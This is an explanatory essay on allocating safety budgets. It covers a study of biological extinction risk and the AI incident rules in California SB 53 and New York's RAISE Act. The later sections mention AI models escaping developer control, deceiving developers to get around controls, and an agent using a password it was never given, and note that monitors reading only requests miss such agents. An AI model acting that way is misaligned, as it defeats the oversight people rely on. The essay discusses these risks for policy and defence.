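Existing records contain no event that wiped out humanity, so a budget based on past frequencies would assign nothing to preventing one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tested whether this was reasonable for biological risks. They estimated the chance of extinction in three ways:

1. **A survey.** Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one.
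2. **Research on dangerous pathogens.** Millett and Snyder-Beattie took Gryphon's estimate for American research, doubled to include misuse, and multiplied it by four to include other countries. This gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, which gives an annual risk between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.
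3. **A power law.** They assumed one biological attack a year, with the chance of killing more than s people equal to s^−0.5. An attack would then kill more than 5 billion people with a probability of 0.000014. They assumed that a tenth of such attacks would end in extinction, for an annual risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gave 5 in 10 million.

Each method has an obvious weakness. The survey was informal, and the organisers had not tested the participants' forecasting ability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the figure of one in 10,000 somewhat arbitrary. The power law extrapolates from data on much smaller attacks to attacks that kill billions.

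For smaller events, they assumed one minor incident a year, based on historical records of terrorism and crime. They also found 18 actual or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, about one every five years. Many took place during wars between great powers, which are rare, so they halved the rate to one every ten years.

They then asked what it would cost to reduce each risk by bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They put the price at $250 billion for a century. Drawing on a World Bank estimate for pandemics, they assumed that this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%. For extinction risks they assumed a cut of only 1%, because an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences. The formula is:

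cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost, N is the expected number of events in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. Each death in a smaller event counts as 50 lost life-years. Extinction would mean the loss of about 10 million billion life-years, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie included future generations and assumed that humanity could otherwise last for more than a million years.

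| Type of event | Expected number in a century | Deaths per event | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 | $25 million–$250 million |
| Larger event | 10 | 100–1,000 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, survey | 0.0005–0.02 | Everyone | $0.13–$5 |
| Extinction, pathogen research | 0.0000016–0.00008 | Everyone | $31–$1,600 |
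| Extinction, power law | 0.00005–0.00014 | Everyone | $18–$50 |

Incidents are at least 5,000 times as common as extinction in every row, yet preventing them is by far the most expensive way to save a year of life. The extinction estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, but even the highest cost, $1,600, is less than 1% of the $250,000 for disasters, the lowest cost among smaller events. The ranking also holds for a much smaller R. If better health systems cut extinction risk by 0.01% instead of 1%, the highest cost would be about $160,000, still less than for disasters.

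The ranking depends much more on whether future generations count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with discount rates of 1% and 5% a year, which make distant lives count for almost nothing. With the survey's estimates, the cost rose to between $770 and $52,000 per life-year, still below the $100,000 that rich countries often consider reasonable for health care. The pathogen research estimates gave $190,000 to $16 million and the power law gave $110,000 to $500,000, which would make ordinary health care the better purchase.

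Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that even these discounted figures favour work on preventing extinction over work on preventing small attacks. The figures support this for incidents, but the range for pathogen research overlaps with the undiscounted cost of preventing disasters, so the advantage over disaster prevention is uncertain.

The calculation also does not compare rival programmes. The same $250 billion buys every reduction in the table, so the rows only show where one programme's benefits come from. A specialised programme could have a very different R. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest that extra policing might be a cheaper way to prevent small attacks, and that there are probably cheaper ways to reduce extinction risk too. One candidate they give is the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, which had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent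 organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. An extra $1 million would more than double the first budget but add only about 1% to the second. This is evidence of neglect, although a larger office prevents harm only if its staff can influence governments.

They don't recommend spending everything on preventing extinction. Their estimates are so uncertain that they want more research into these risks before anyone commits large sums.

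### Which AI risks get attention now

Public documents show which AI risks developers and lawmakers have chosen to address, but contain much less information about how much money goes to each. For example, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves out ordinary mistakes.

California's law on frontier AI makes a similar choice. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) names both "malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The AI model must also have done one of three things:

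- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The first is misuse if the person seeking help means harm, and the third is usually misalignment. The second could be either, depending on whether someone told the model to do it. If a model gave a hospital fatally wrong doses for 60 patients, that would be a serious accident, but it would probably fit none of the three.

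Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state.

| Incident | Usual category |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury | Misuse |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Misuse or misalignment |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Misalignment |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Misalignment |

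Only the last can count before anyone is harmed, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. New York's RAISE Act covers much the same incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most of them, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

These lists are based on how severe incidents are, not how often they happen. In the AI Incident Database, unintentional incidents outnumber intentional ones, and many are ordinary errors that neither state would classify as critical. A lawmaker who set priorities from that record would have started with AI systems' biased decisions and faulty advice. A law on catastrophes can reasonably omit these errors if other laws cover them, but its list of incidents is then a poor guide to how a developer should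 divide its entire safety budget.

California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics. One topic, the security of model weights, mainly concerns misuse. Another, the risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that models get around oversight, mainly concerns misalignment. The other eight, such as outside assessment and incident response, apply to both. None of the ten requires a company to disclose how it divides its money or staff, so a company can give two risks equal space in its framework while spending most of its budget on one.

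Both states say that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That is close to the premise that effort should follow expected harm. It makes sense as a minimum standard of care, since a company shouldn't ignore a large danger just because it is expensive to reduce. But once a company has met that standard, the marginal rule is a better guide to spending any money left.

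### Measures that reduce both kinds of harm

The choice between accidents and misuse matters less when one measure reduces both. Suppose $1 million spent on a specialised accident programme prevents five deaths, and the same amount spent on a specialised misuse programme also prevents five. A shared measure that prevents three deaths of each kind for $1 million saves six lives, so it should come first. A developer that budgets for the two problems separately could reject it, because the specialised programme prevents more deaths in each category.

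Better health systems are a clear example, because doctors can detect and treat an outbreak without knowing whether it began naturally, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. Three AI safety measures have similar advantages:

- **Monitoring** can catch a customer asking for help with a crime and an agent using a password it was never given. But a monitor that reads only customers' requests will miss the agent, because the customer may have asked for nothing worse than a sales report. The developer also has to monitor what the model does.
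- **Staged release** gives a model to a small group before everyone else. Testers may find faults that would otherwise affect every customer, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did, along with tricks that attackers could use. It works less well for a security fix, because attackers can exploit the old version while customers wait.
- **Incident reporting** lets other developers fix a weakness before it causes more harm. Airlines encourage pilots and mechanics to report mistakes by promising not to retaliate, according to CBS News. Attackers won't report themselves, so for misuse the developer has to rely on monitoring, victims and the police.

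Incident reporting also improves later spending decisions, because recent AI cases deserve much more weight than old laboratory accidents. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the critical incidents it has reviewed. If those totals separate theft of model weights from loss of control, developers could begin to replace the historical ratio with one from their own industry, at least for severe incidents.
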